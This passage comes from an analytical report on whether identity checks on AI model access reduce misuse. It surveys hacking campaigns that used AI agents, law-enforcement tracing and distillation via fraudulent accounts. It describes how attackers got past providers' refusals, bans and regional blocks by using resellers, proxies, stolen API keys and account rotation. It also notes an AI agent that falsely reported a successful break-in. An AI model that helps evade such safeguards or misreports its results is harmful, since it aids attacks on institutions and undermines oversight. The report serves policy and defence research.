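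For identity checks, the model matters more than the harness. Even if Anthropic verified every customer of its models, the check wouldn't affect someone using Claude Code with a DeepSeek model.

### The South Korean banks

From late September to early October 2026, an attacker broke into several South Korean financial institutions and stole customer data. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) counts at least nine banks that reported attacks or that local media named as targets. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that at least 68,000 people were affected. Most of them were at Yegaram Savings Bank (about 40,000) and Shinhan Bank (about 25,000).

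The security company CrowdStrike reported on 7 October, in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), that the attacker had used ARTEX, a free Chinese tool that automates penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). ARTEX has no model of its own. It connects to outside ones such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026).

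*Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) gives the most complete account of how the attacker used each model. The attacker used ARTEX to find weaknesses and break into specific services, including one bank's loan enquiry service for brokers and another's mobile system for employees. This copy of ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker ran additional Claude Code sessions on GLM-5.3 and on Grok 4.6, from the American company xAI.

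Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike as saying that the attacker probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller. It adds that nobody has said which model answered in the other Claude Code sessions. In some sessions, the attacker asked where criminals sell stolen Korean data and requested a CV. Several news reports say the attacker made these requests to Claude, and CrowdStrike names Claude among the models involved, so a Claude model may well have answered, though the published details don't confirm this.

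The case is therefore weaker evidence that the attacker preferred Claude than the headlines suggest. The break-ins relied mainly on v4.1-flash, a model from DeepSeek, which usually publishes its weights, while the best evidence of Claude's use concerns a CV and questions about selling data. The attacker also had GLM-5.3, the strongest openly available model for hacking at the time, but used it only to supplement the DeepSeek model. Judging by its name, v4.1-flash is one of DeepSeek's lighter models, so the attacker may have found a cheap model good enough for most of the work.

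The attacker seems to have paid a reseller for access to a model that its developer normally lets people download. This fits the earlier conclusion that hosted access is the easy alternative to a closed model.

ARTEX's developer stopped publishing the tool on 8 October because of the misuse. Bot Mutiny reports that versions derived from ARTEX's code remain available in English and Korean. As with model weights, a developer cannot recall a harness after publishing it.

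### An operator with four harnesses

The clearest record of an attacker trying out different models comes from Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It studied a Chinese-speaking operator in Zhuhai, in southern China, whose AI agent had accidentally made the whole working folder public. The recovered settings covered four harnesses:

| Harness | Model | How the operator reached it | What the records show |
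|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own API | It chose targets and attempted break-ins without help, but none succeeded |
| Codex, from OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | An outside proxy service | Signs of use in folders for developing exploits, but no conversations |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus | The same proxy service | Connection tests and one request to install software |
| Qwen Code, from Alibaba | GLM-5, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Alibaba's API | Two sessions |

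In a session on 7 May 2026, the operator gave DeepSeek's model an initial task, and Unit 42 recovered no further instructions. The model looked for known flaws, fetched public attack code and searched for vulnerable systems. When it got nowhere with the first software it chose, it tried a more widely used program. That failed too, because the systems it found required a login that the attack couldn't get past. Unit 42 thinks the attack came close to succeeding and would have worked on less carefully configured targets.

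In manual attacks, the operator took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers. DeepSeek's model had the most ambitious task in this campaign, but Unit 42 doesn't link it to any of the confirmed damage.

GPT-5.4, a closed model, may have helped this attacker more than the open-weight models did. Unit 42 noticed that the folders in which Codex had full access matched the successful campaigns. Codex may therefore have helped write the exploits used in them, but the operator had turned off the storage of Codex conversations, so the recovered files can't show what the model did or whether it did anything useful.

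Unit 42 concludes that the operator probably settled on DeepSeek because the Western companies' controls hindered its work. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests. Before Unit 42 contacted it, OpenAI had also disabled an account that it believes belonged to this campaign. Of the five campaigns, this one comes closest to showing displacement, where one provider refuses the work and the operator does it with another's model.

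The operator may have had other reasons to use DeepSeek's model, which is cheap and available in Zhuhai without a foreign proxy. The obstacles OpenAI described were refusals and a ban, not an identity check. The case shows that safeguards can push an attacker elsewhere, but it doesn't show how the operator would have responded to a request for identification.

### Toolkits that combine or swap models

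Hunt.io, a company that searches the internet for attackers' servers, found two more Chinese-language operations. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes the first, which the company discovered in June while tracking the TencShell malware. An open folder held more than 2,400 files, including stolen data and records of AI sessions from 8 to 12 June. Claude Code ran commands and kept track of the work, while DeepSeek-v4-pro planned attacks and wrote scripts.

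Hunt.io calls this a "two-model split", which is misleading. In its fuller description, Claude Code ran on DeepSeek-v4-pro, so the operators may not have used a Claude model at all. Hunt.io doesn't say whether they ran DeepSeek-v4-pro themselves or reached it through DeepSeek, another host or a reseller.

In this campaign, the operators broke into an Afghan government system that receives citizens' complaints and took the identity numbers of Thai government employees. They also breached two Taiwanese companies and extracted administrators' account data from a large payment processor. Unlike the operator in Zhuhai, they succeeded with a DeepSeek model doing the reasoning. That probably makes TencShell the strongest of the five cases for critics of identity checks, although the files can't show how much the operators would have managed without AI.

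The second operation used a framework its operator called SecFlow, which divided an attack among several AI workers. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), published in September, lists five profiles from which the operator could choose:

- Claude, through a private relay and a Claude harness
- DeepSeek-v4-pro, through a private relay and Alibaba's Qwen Code
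- a model labelled DeepSeek-v4-pro, through a private relay and a Claude harness
- DeepSeek-v4-pro, through DeepSeek's own API and Qwen Code
- Qwen, through Alibaba's API and Qwen Code

The third profile shows why an investigator shouldn't infer the model from the harness. The recovered files include session records from both Claude and Qwen tools, and Hunt.io says that workers of all three kinds took part. A Claude model therefore probably did some of the work, but the settings alone can't prove it because the Claude profile went through the operator's own relay. The settings also don't show how the work was divided.

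The operator took over systems belonging to the government of Fengtai, a district of Beijing, and copied 822 staff account records and some patients' health information. The operator also gained full control of a database behind a university's campus cards. The AI workers organised the break-ins, which relied on ordinary scripts, public attack code and leaked passwords.

They also made mistakes. One worker reported a successful break-in without evidence, and others kept acting on the claim while more than 27 follow-up tests failed. A better model might have caught the error sooner, which would be one practical disadvantage of losing access to the best one. But it isn't clear which model made the claim, so this is only weak evidence.

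More importantly, SecFlow shows how easy it can be to change models. Its operator could switch from Claude to DeepSeek by selecting another profile and keep the same tasks, tools and stored results. For someone with a system like this, losing a Claude account is a minor interruption unless Claude was doing something the other models couldn't.

### A campaign that probably used Claude

The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* describes the campaign with the best evidence that an attacker used a Claude model. Researchers at the site, which publishes detailed accounts of break-ins, found a server with more than 13,000 files, including stolen data from April 2026. The attacker had scanned millions of internet addresses for one known flaw and broken into the systems of more than 900 organisations.

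The operator used Claude Code to understand the scanning program, fix its failures and improve it. A second harness, OpenClaw, had a setting that named Claude Sonnet 4.6. The records also contain reasoning that The DFIR Report attributes to Claude. So a Claude model probably helped build and maintain the operation, though the scanner carried out the mass attacks.

The setting referred to a "pool", and the server held databases for relaying AI requests, so the operator may have spread requests across several accounts or keys. An API key is a secret code that identifies the customer to bill, and anyone who has it can use it. Keys for AI services were the largest category of stolen credentials the operator had collected on the server, ahead of those for cloud computing and payments. The DFIR Report doesn't say that the pool contained stolen keys.

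Sonnet 4.6 was not Anthropic's most powerful model even at the time. The campaign that broke into the most systems of the five apparently relied on a mid-range closed model to improve an attack on an already public flaw.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have found

The providers' reports contain much more evidence that attackers want closed models. Anthropic's September report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. A state-backed group could presumably afford to rent hardware and run an open-weight model privately, but this one did much of its work on Claude, where Anthropic could see it.

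Others reached Claude with stolen keys. A lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign using only other customers' keys. The activist targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14 of them. Criminals from the ShinyHunters network used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Attackers may have stolen access to Claude partly because it was better, but as Anthropic points out, a stolen key also provides free computing and hides the attacker behind the key's owner. The theft therefore doesn't prove that Claude's quality was the reason. An attacker using a stolen Claude key might be content with DeepSeek if the key stopped working.

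Clearer evidence comes from a Russian-speaking criminal who targeted roughly thirty AI companies in about four days and tried more than a dozen ways of getting into a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed. The effort suggests that the attacker did not think a downloadable model could replace the Claude model.

All the hacking cases in Anthropic's report involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, and none involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic credits the stronger safeguards on those two models. That may be the reason, but Anthropic could also have missed some misuse. The attackers it found did serious damage without the best closed model, so keeping only that model ahead of open-weight models would not have prevented their attacks.

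OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts and make images for fake social media accounts. Some of these accounts posed as Americans worried about electricity prices. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so the groups used VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI had reported in February that China's strategy for such operations favours open-weight Chinese models run locally. OpenAI says it can't tell why these groups chose ChatGPT instead.

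The choice of a closed model is hard to explain by need, since open-weight models can easily write short comments and the posts attracted almost no attention anyway. Habit, better images or more natural English could have played a part. The example suggests that people don't always leave a closed model as soon as an adequate open-weight one exists.

Many misusers use both open-weight models and models behind an API. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it was increasingly catching people who appeared to use several models. One group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine an automated phishing system that the group wanted to run on DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). OpenAI also confirmed that someone it had banned was the same person Anthropic had described in its own report.

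The phishing example supports including in C what a misuser can do with both kinds of model. If a misuser designs a system once with ChatGPT and then runs it thousands of times with DeepSeek, banning them from ChatGPT after the design is finished achieves little. Banning them before then might prevent more harm than a comparison of the two models' phishing messages would suggest.

### Would an identity check have stopped them?

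An identity check by OpenAI or Anthropic would have had quite different effects on these attackers, depending on how they reached their models:

| Attacker | Route to the models | Likely effect of a check by OpenAI or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean banks | DeepSeek, probably through a reseller | None on the main model |
| TencShell | Not reported | None on DeepSeek-v4-pro |
| SecFlow | Private relays and Chinese companies' APIs | Might remove Claude, but leaves DeepSeek and Qwen |
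| Operator in Zhuhai | DeepSeek directly, and American models through a proxy | Applies to whoever holds the proxy's accounts |
| Bissa | Claude, apparently through a relay | Depends on who owned the accounts |
| French-speaking activist | Claude, with stolen keys | None if the keys' owners have already passed |

In these cases, evading identity checks looks at least as important as switching models, which critics of the checks tend to stress. Several attackers used American models, apparently without opening an ordinary account in their own name. Verifying account holders doesn't stop someone else from using a stolen API key, but providers can watch for unusual use and help customers keep their keys secret. OpenAI's approval rule for resellers addresses access through proxies.

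For this kind of hacking, the share of misusers who get past the check (e) may therefore be well above the 0.3 in the worked example. Another reason to think so is that, according to Anthropic's report, the criminal who attacked the AI companies also ran software that got through identity checks at exchanges and online marketplaces, and tricked other people into completing checks for accounts the criminal then used.

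The same evidence suggests that closed models still offer attackers something. Proxies cost money and can cheat their customers, and stolen keys stop working when their owners notice. People put up with this partly because they expect Claude or GPT to give them something DeepSeek wouldn't. An identity check that made these routes scarcer or more expensive could be useful even if it seldom caught anyone signing up directly.

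The cases suggest that open-weight models are good enough for break-ins that exploit known flaws and weak configurations, and that attackers with several models can easily switch between them. They provide little evidence about harder attacks, where the capability gap should be largest, or about amateurs, who are less likely to know about relays and resellers.

### Who is missing from the evidence

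All five recovered campaigns were discovered because someone left files open to the internet. Careful attackers are less likely to do that and are also the most likely to run a model on hardware they control. The absence of self-hosting from these cases is therefore weak evidence that self-hosting is rare.

The surviving files also make some tools easier to detect than others. Claude Code had saved histories on several of the servers, but the operator in Zhuhai had stopped Codex from storing conversations. An investigator who counted saved conversations would conclude that this operator hardly used OpenAI's model, whether or not that was true.

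Four of the five operators apparently worked in Chinese, and at least two seem to have been in China. People there can easily use DeepSeek and Qwen, while OpenAI bars them from its services. Location may therefore explain the operators' heavy use of Chinese models better than quality does, and criminals in Europe or America might choose differently.

That makes these cases more useful in one respect. For customers in China, OpenAI's regional ban is stricter than an identity check, because no document will satisfy it. The attackers responded in both of the ways the formula allows for, doing much of their work with Chinese models and, in some cases, using proxies or VPNs to get around the ban.

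Provider reports have the opposite weakness, because they cover only people who used the provider's own models. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse of Claude between March 2025 and March 2026. An attacker who went straight to a downloaded model would not be among them, so these figures can't show what share of attackers prefer closed models. Anthropic also says that it chose the cases in its September report because they were notable or new, and that they are not typical misuse.

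Most attacks leave no comparable record. The Korea Herald's *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026) cites a lawmaker's figures on 18 suspected overseas attacks on South Korean financial companies since 2024, including 16 in which nobody has identified the attacker. A percentage based on the five recovered campaigns would not be a reliable estimate for the rest.

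### What data would settle the question

To measure displacement, researchers would need to follow the same misusers before and after a check. They could start with Anthropic's introduction of identity checks on 8 July 2026 or OpenAI's reseller rule on 20 November. But simply comparing misuse before and after either date could easily mislead. For example, GLM-5.3 came out five weeks after Anthropic's change, so a rise in the use of open-weight models that autumn might have had nothing to do with identity checks.

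A provider could solve this by requiring identity checks for a random half of its existing accounts a month before the other half. Later, it would identify the accounts in each half that had been running malicious campaigns before the checks began. Companies that host open-weight models would then search their records from that month for the same campaigns.

Suppose each half contained 100 campaigns. If 20 from the unchecked half and 50 from the checked half appeared at the other hosts, the check moved about 30 campaigns there. Without the unchecked half for comparison, all 50 would look displaced, although about 20 would have used those hosts anyway. These numbers are invented, but the cases above suggest the correction could be large, because many attackers already use several models.

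Hosts can't see people who run a model privately, so the study would also need to count victims. Security companies that investigate break-ins could record how many victims each campaign had, whatever model the attackers used. If campaigns in the checked half had as many victims as those in the unchecked half, the check prevented little harm during that month. If they had clearly fewer, it prevented some harm, even if most of the attackers found another model.

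## What a verified identity adds after misuse has happened

Evasion and switching both reduce how much misuse an identity check can prevent. Defenders of these checks, such as the consultant Sean McHale, put more weight on how they help after misuse has happened. A passport can't show what its holder intends to do, but it gives the provider a person to look for if the account turns out to be a criminal's. On this view, a check can still be useful when it fails to keep a misuser out.

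A verified name is useful to the extent that it adds to the payment details, network addresses, device information and conversations a host usually has already.

### Where in an investigation a name helps

| Step | What the provider can already use | What a verified identity adds |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing suspicious use | Conversations and patterns of requests | Almost nothing |
| Linking one person's accounts | Payment details, network addresses, devices | A lot, if every account goes through the check |
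| Banning the person | The same records | A ban that covers the person's other accounts |
| Preserving records | Logs and account data | Nothing |
| Giving records to police | The name the user typed, email, payment details | A name backed by a document |
| Deterring others | News of bans and prosecutions | A reminder, before any misuse, that the provider knows who the user is |

Providers detect misuse from what people do with the model. A verified name might help a reviewer tell a security researcher from an intruder, but it can't reveal misuse that nobody has noticed.

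Verification should help most with linking a person's accounts. Cards, addresses and devices change, and people who share a home or office may share all three, so a match between two accounts can mislead. A document and a face are more stable. But OpenAI and Anthropic verify only some users, and neither can match a banned person's passport to an account it has never verified.

A mistaken ban also does more harm when it applies to a verified person rather than a single account, because it shuts that person out until an appeal succeeds. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, roughly one for every ten appeals.

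Investigators then have to act before the provider deletes the records. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) promises to preserve an account's data for up to 90 days when police ask, and for another 90 if they ask again. It warns that without such a request it may not have kept the records.

American police can get an account holder's name from OpenAI with a subpoena, a formal demand for records, but they need a search warrant or its equivalent to get the conversations. A verified name is therefore easier for police to get than the conversations, and more reliable than whatever the user typed when signing up.

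Companies can also go to the police themselves. Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8* reports that Anthropic's new policy lets the company share a consumer's conversations with police on a good-faith belief, without a court order. The policy doesn't cover API accounts.

### How often governments ask for records

OpenAI reported 71 government requests for data about its users for the second half of 2024 and 309 for the same period of 2025. The figures in its *Trust & transparency* add up to 794 for the first half of 2026, about eleven times the number for late 2024.

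| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Content means what users typed or uploaded and what the model returned. Non-content data includes names, email addresses, payment information and transaction history. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of the non-content requests, covering 307 accounts, and 62 of the content requests, covering 84 accounts. It disclosed data for only one of the ten emergency requests. These figures exclude US national security demands, which the law lets OpenAI report only as a range. The range for that period was 0 to 249.

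Anthropic reported no government requests for user data in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received 22, of which 20 were for non-content data and two were for content, and it provided data for nine of them. Governments also asked it seven times to preserve data, on 29 accounts in total.

In each period, between 72% and 80% of the requests OpenAI received were for non-content data, the kind that an identity check improves. This partly supports the tracing argument, but judging how much a check would add also requires knowing how often the name OpenAI handed over was false or missing, which the reports don't include.

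These numbers are tiny compared with the number of bans. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, and probably most involve nothing that police would pursue. Nearly everyone a provider catches only loses their account. Getting better at linking accounts would therefore affect many more people than keeping better records for police.

### Would a document check have changed the outcome?

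Identity verification helps police more when they have a conversation and need to find the person behind it than when they already know the person and want the conversations.

*Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. US Homeland Security agents were trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that carried child abuse material. The administrator told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers. The agents asked OpenAI for the name, address, payment data and other conversations of whoever had typed those prompts, and OpenAI sent them a spreadsheet.

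Investigators did not need a verified identity to identify the suspect. According to heise's *Precedent*, the suspect had already mentioned medical examinations, seven years in Germany and a father who had served in Afghanistan, and these details were enough. A document check would not have changed the result here, but it might have if the suspect had been more discreet, because investigators had the suspect's words and needed a name.

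In Florida, a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT in detail how he planned to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI detected the conversations, reviewed them and reported him to the FBI (박, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, 2026). The FBI passed the records to the local sheriff about six days before the arrest, and detectives compared them with texts he had sent to the woman (Huxiu, *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人*, 2026). He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

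The authorities apparently found him without an identity check, so one could at most have saved them some time. The matching texts were also better evidence than a passport scan would have been, because they indicated that he had written the threats himself. A scan would have shown only whose account it was.

*ChatGPT spriječio ubojstvo dječaka (8), uzbuna stigla do FBI-ja, uhićen 36-godišnji poljoprivrednik* (Barić, 2026) reports a similar case in Brazil. ChatGPT's safety system flagged a 36-year-old farmer who planned to kill his eight-year-old son, the warning reached the FBI, and police arrested him. A provider's alert can evidently lead to an arrest in another country if the police there act on it.

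Verification adds less when police already have a suspect. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, mentions that the FBI used a warrant to obtain a suspect's Grok conversations from xAI. The FBI knew who the suspect was and could say whose account it wanted. After a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI identified an account that it believed was linked to the suspect, according to eWEEK's *Florida AG’s OpenAI Probe Expands Beyond FSU Shooting Claims*. In cases like these, investigators don't need a verified name to find the suspect, though it could help them find all of the suspect's accounts.

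The strongest case for verification comes from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, where an attacker killed eight people on 10 February 2026 (CP24, 2026). OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, disclosed in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the attacker had also used a second account. OpenAI's system for detecting returning banned users had missed it, and the company discovered it only after the attacker's name became public.

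If OpenAI had verified the holders of both accounts, it would probably have recognised the second one immediately. Reviewers could then have read the new conversations knowing about the old ones. But this would have meant checking ordinary chat users, and in 2025 OpenAI's checks were aimed at developers.

It is much less certain that an identity check would have prevented the killings. The attacker could have used another chatbot, or none. O'Leary also says OpenAI would refer the June account to the police under its present rules. A lower reporting threshold might therefore have mattered more than an identity check, and it would not have required users to submit identity documents.

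### How CrowdStrike traced the bank suspect

CrowdStrike found a possible suspect in the attacks on South Korean banks without any identity register. Coker reports that it connected all the attacks to one network address. An open folder on the server there contained instructions for Claude Code that mentioned a second address, in Hong Kong. More open folders at that address held the histories of the attacker's AI sessions. In one session, the user gave a Telegram name and a location in Maoming, Guangdong province, when asking for a CV.

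CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wants money. Claims Journal quotes CrowdStrike's reasons: the Chinese tool and the prompts in Chinese. The firm says only that the personal details "likely" belong to the attacker. Avis conflates these two judgements by applying the moderate confidence to the idea that the attacker may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong.

The details are doubtful. The user first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19, and later an age of 26 (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). Reuters rang a phone number from CrowdStrike's report, and the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter. Nobody had named or charged the suspect when Stanciuc (2026) described the findings on 8 October in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*.

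So Avis goes too far in saying that the hacker "was caught" without an identity check. Avis also says that the attacker was not hiding. The attacker did leave some folders open, but had also taken precautions. According to Lee, South Korean police had found 28 network addresses connected with the attacks and said that most had served to conceal the attacker's traces.

A verified account could have confirmed whose details these are, which is still unconfirmed. If the attacker had a Claude account in their own name, Anthropic could compare its records with the CV. This would not have worked for the main model, since the attacker probably reached it through a reseller, and an identity check by the model's provider would have produced the reseller's name.

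The case suggests that investigators can sometimes make substantial progress without a register when an attacker makes a mistake, though a register might have helped them finish the investigation. It provides little evidence about attackers who make no such mistake.

### Why tracing needs logs

To trace misuse, an investigator has to connect the act to an account and the account to a person. Verification helps only with the second connection. If a provider keeps identity records for three years but deletes conversations after a month, then six months after an attack it could give police a list of its customers but not say which one planned the attack. Some companies that host open-weight models promise to keep no data, so checking identity documents there would help very little with tracing.

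Keeping logs also puts the privacy of users who have done nothing wrong at risk. Pfefferkorn's rule for stored user data is "if you keep it, they will come", meaning that governments will eventually ask for it. The dark-web warrant was narrow because it was limited to one account that had received particular long answers. Pfefferkorn worries that governments will later use warrants to identify everyone who typed a certain prompt. A provider that had verified its users could answer such a warrant with a list of real names, including those of people who had typed the prompt for innocent reasons. A provider can make longer retention a condition of an approved-user programme, but that is a lot to ask of every customer.

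When someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, no provider has a log that police could obtain with a warrant. Police can still look for other evidence, such as stolen data, payments or messages to victims, but the model's developer can't help them.

The user's own machine may hold a record, however. CrowdStrike found the session histories on servers the attacker controlled, and a harness can save such files whichever model it uses. CrowdStrike could have made much the same discovery if the attacker had run every model privately. But an attacker can delete or secure those files, whereas a provider's logs don't depend on the user's carelessness.

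### Names that mislead and suspects out of reach

When someone uses a stolen, borrowed or resold account, the verified identity is the wrong person's. The activist in Anthropic's September report used other customers' keys, so document checks would have identified the victims of the theft. Verification could make this error worse, because a passport and a face scan look much more convincing than a name typed into a form.

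Investigators have to treat a verified name as a lead and check it against older kinds of record, such as login locations and devices. If the named person usually logs in from Lyon on one laptop, and the harmful requests came from another country and an unfamiliar device, the account holder is more likely to be a victim than a suspect. OpenAI recognises this problem in its policy, which gives a compromised account as an example of when notifying the user about a government request could be counterproductive. Business verification identifies only the company, so investigators still have to work out which employee made the requests.

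Even a correct name may not lead to an arrest. Police outside the United States can sometimes get data directly from OpenAI's American company, but otherwise they must use a legal assistance treaty or another government-to-government route. If that takes longer than the preservation period, the records may be gone. Even with the records, the police still need another country to act against the suspect.

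*Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists* (Jhoo, 2026) reports that South Korean police expanded the team investigating the bank hacking from 28 people to 43, adding specialists in forensics and international cooperation. When asked about the possible suspect in Guangdong, China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the case.

Seoul police broke up a ring of seven suspects in South Korea. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that the group allegedly stole 8.2 million pieces of data from more than 90 organisations and used AI tools to hack 60 of them. The alleged leader was in detention when police sent the case to prosecutors. Police have not said how they traced the group, so the case isn't evidence for or against identity checks. But the group had demanded money from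 38 victims, and extortion can give police leads that don't involve an AI company.

### Deterrence

Tracing could be worthwhile even if it seldom led to an arrest, as long as the prospect of being traced deterred misuse. The actual risk is small. OpenAI received 794 government requests in six months, while more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week. But people respond to the risk they perceive, and being asked for a passport may make that risk feel much larger.

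The formula for the harm a check averts already includes part of this effect, since it counts the people who see the request to verify their identity and leave. The additional benefit comes from people who verify, stay, and then refrain from something they would otherwise have done.

Deterrence fails with people who don't think about consequences. The Florida analyst, for example, wrote out his plans on a service that scans for violent threats. Huxiu also points out that users who fear monitoring may censor themselves, so someone with violent thoughts might hide them from people who could help.

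### Who stays to be traced

Critics can argue that if careful misusers move to open-weight models and careless ones keep using APIs, identity checks will help trace many minor offenders but few dangerous ones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people misuse a hosted model. Of these, 900 are careless and do 1 unit of harm each, and 100 are careful and do 50 units each. Without an identity check, investigators trace 20% of the careless people and 5% of the careful ones. The check doubles both rates, but 100 careless people and 90 careful ones move to open-weight models and can't be traced.

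| | Careless | Careful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People traced without a check | 180 | 5 | 185 |
| People who stay after the check | 800 | 10 | 810 |
| People traced with a check | 320 | 1 | 321 |
| Harm done by those traced, without a check | 180 | 250 | 430 |
| Harm done by those traced, with a check | 320 | 50 | 370 |

The identity check increases the number of people traced by almost three-quarters, but the total harm those people caused falls from 430 units to 370. A provider that published only the number of offenders identified would therefore appear to be doing very well.

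Defenders of the check can reply that careless offenders often do serious harm. If each careless person in the example does 10 units of harm instead of 1, the harm done by those traced rises from 2,050 units without the check to 3,250 with it. The argument therefore depends on how dangerous careless people are. AI is probably making them more dangerous, because they no longer need much skill.

The bank attacker who left those folders open is a good example. In *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, Moon (2026) asked Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled person to do, and Meyers replied, "All of it." South Korean regulators have confirmed hacking incidents at 16 financial companies that exposed the data of roughly 100,000 people, though this attacker may not be responsible for all of them.

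Someone planning to kill a person has little reason to set up an open-weight model. They don't need the best model, and may be confiding in a chatbot rather than looking for technical help. They are therefore likely to stay on a service where the provider can see their conversations.

Tracing a user prevents harm only if it happens before the next offence. Identifying a fraudster after the first victim can protect many later ones. If someone plans a single attack, a verified name can prevent harm only while the person is still talking about it, as it might have done with the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case.

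## How identity checks may change the open-weight models themselves

Identity checks on closed models could change how capable open-weight models are, which critics of the checks usually take as given. The checks could leave open-weight developers further behind by making distillation harder. They could also drive honest customers to those developers, and the added revenue could help them catch up.

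### Why distillation takes so many accounts

Distillation takes a huge number of prompts. A developer collects the closed model's answers to train on, and may also have the closed model grade the new model's work or invent practice tasks for it. A single account doing all this would stand out. Chinese developers also have to hide where they are, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access in China.

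Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). In June, it told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The table gives Anthropic's figures and lists Alibaba's alleged targets from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report by the American think tank SCSP.

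| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it was allegedly after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, controlling a computer, understanding images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering and long tasks |

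Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day for 45 days, or about 26 a day for each of its 25,000 accounts. A busy programmer could easily send that many. Anthropic says the developers it named in February bought access from proxy services. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

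Identity checks make accounts harder to replace. If every account needs a different person with a passport and a live face, a campaign of this size needs 25,000 people, and anyone whose account is banned can't be used again. At an invented price of $100 per borrowed identity, they would cost $2.5 million, which a large AI company could afford. Finding that many willing people would be harder. A developer that found only 500 would have to send 1,280 exchanges a day through each account, which the host would be more likely to notice. Verification may therefore help mainly by making the host's other detection methods work better.

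A partial check may just move fraudulent traffic to other routes. By February, Anthropic had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Alibaba's alleged campaign began two months later and was larger than the other three combined. Proxy networks also use cloud companies that resell Claude, so a check on Anthropic's own API leaves a gap unless those companies verify their customers too.

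Blocking most of the traffic may not remove most of the benefit, either. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to pass its R1 model's reasoning ability on to smaller models. If checks had stopped 90% of MiniMax's alleged traffic, 1.3 million exchanges would still have got through. Many of those would have made poor training examples, and tool use may need more data than mathematics, so MiniMax would have lost some of the benefit, but it could still have had enough for a useful training set.

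### Allegations and denials

The US government has made similar accusations. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*.

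On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy.

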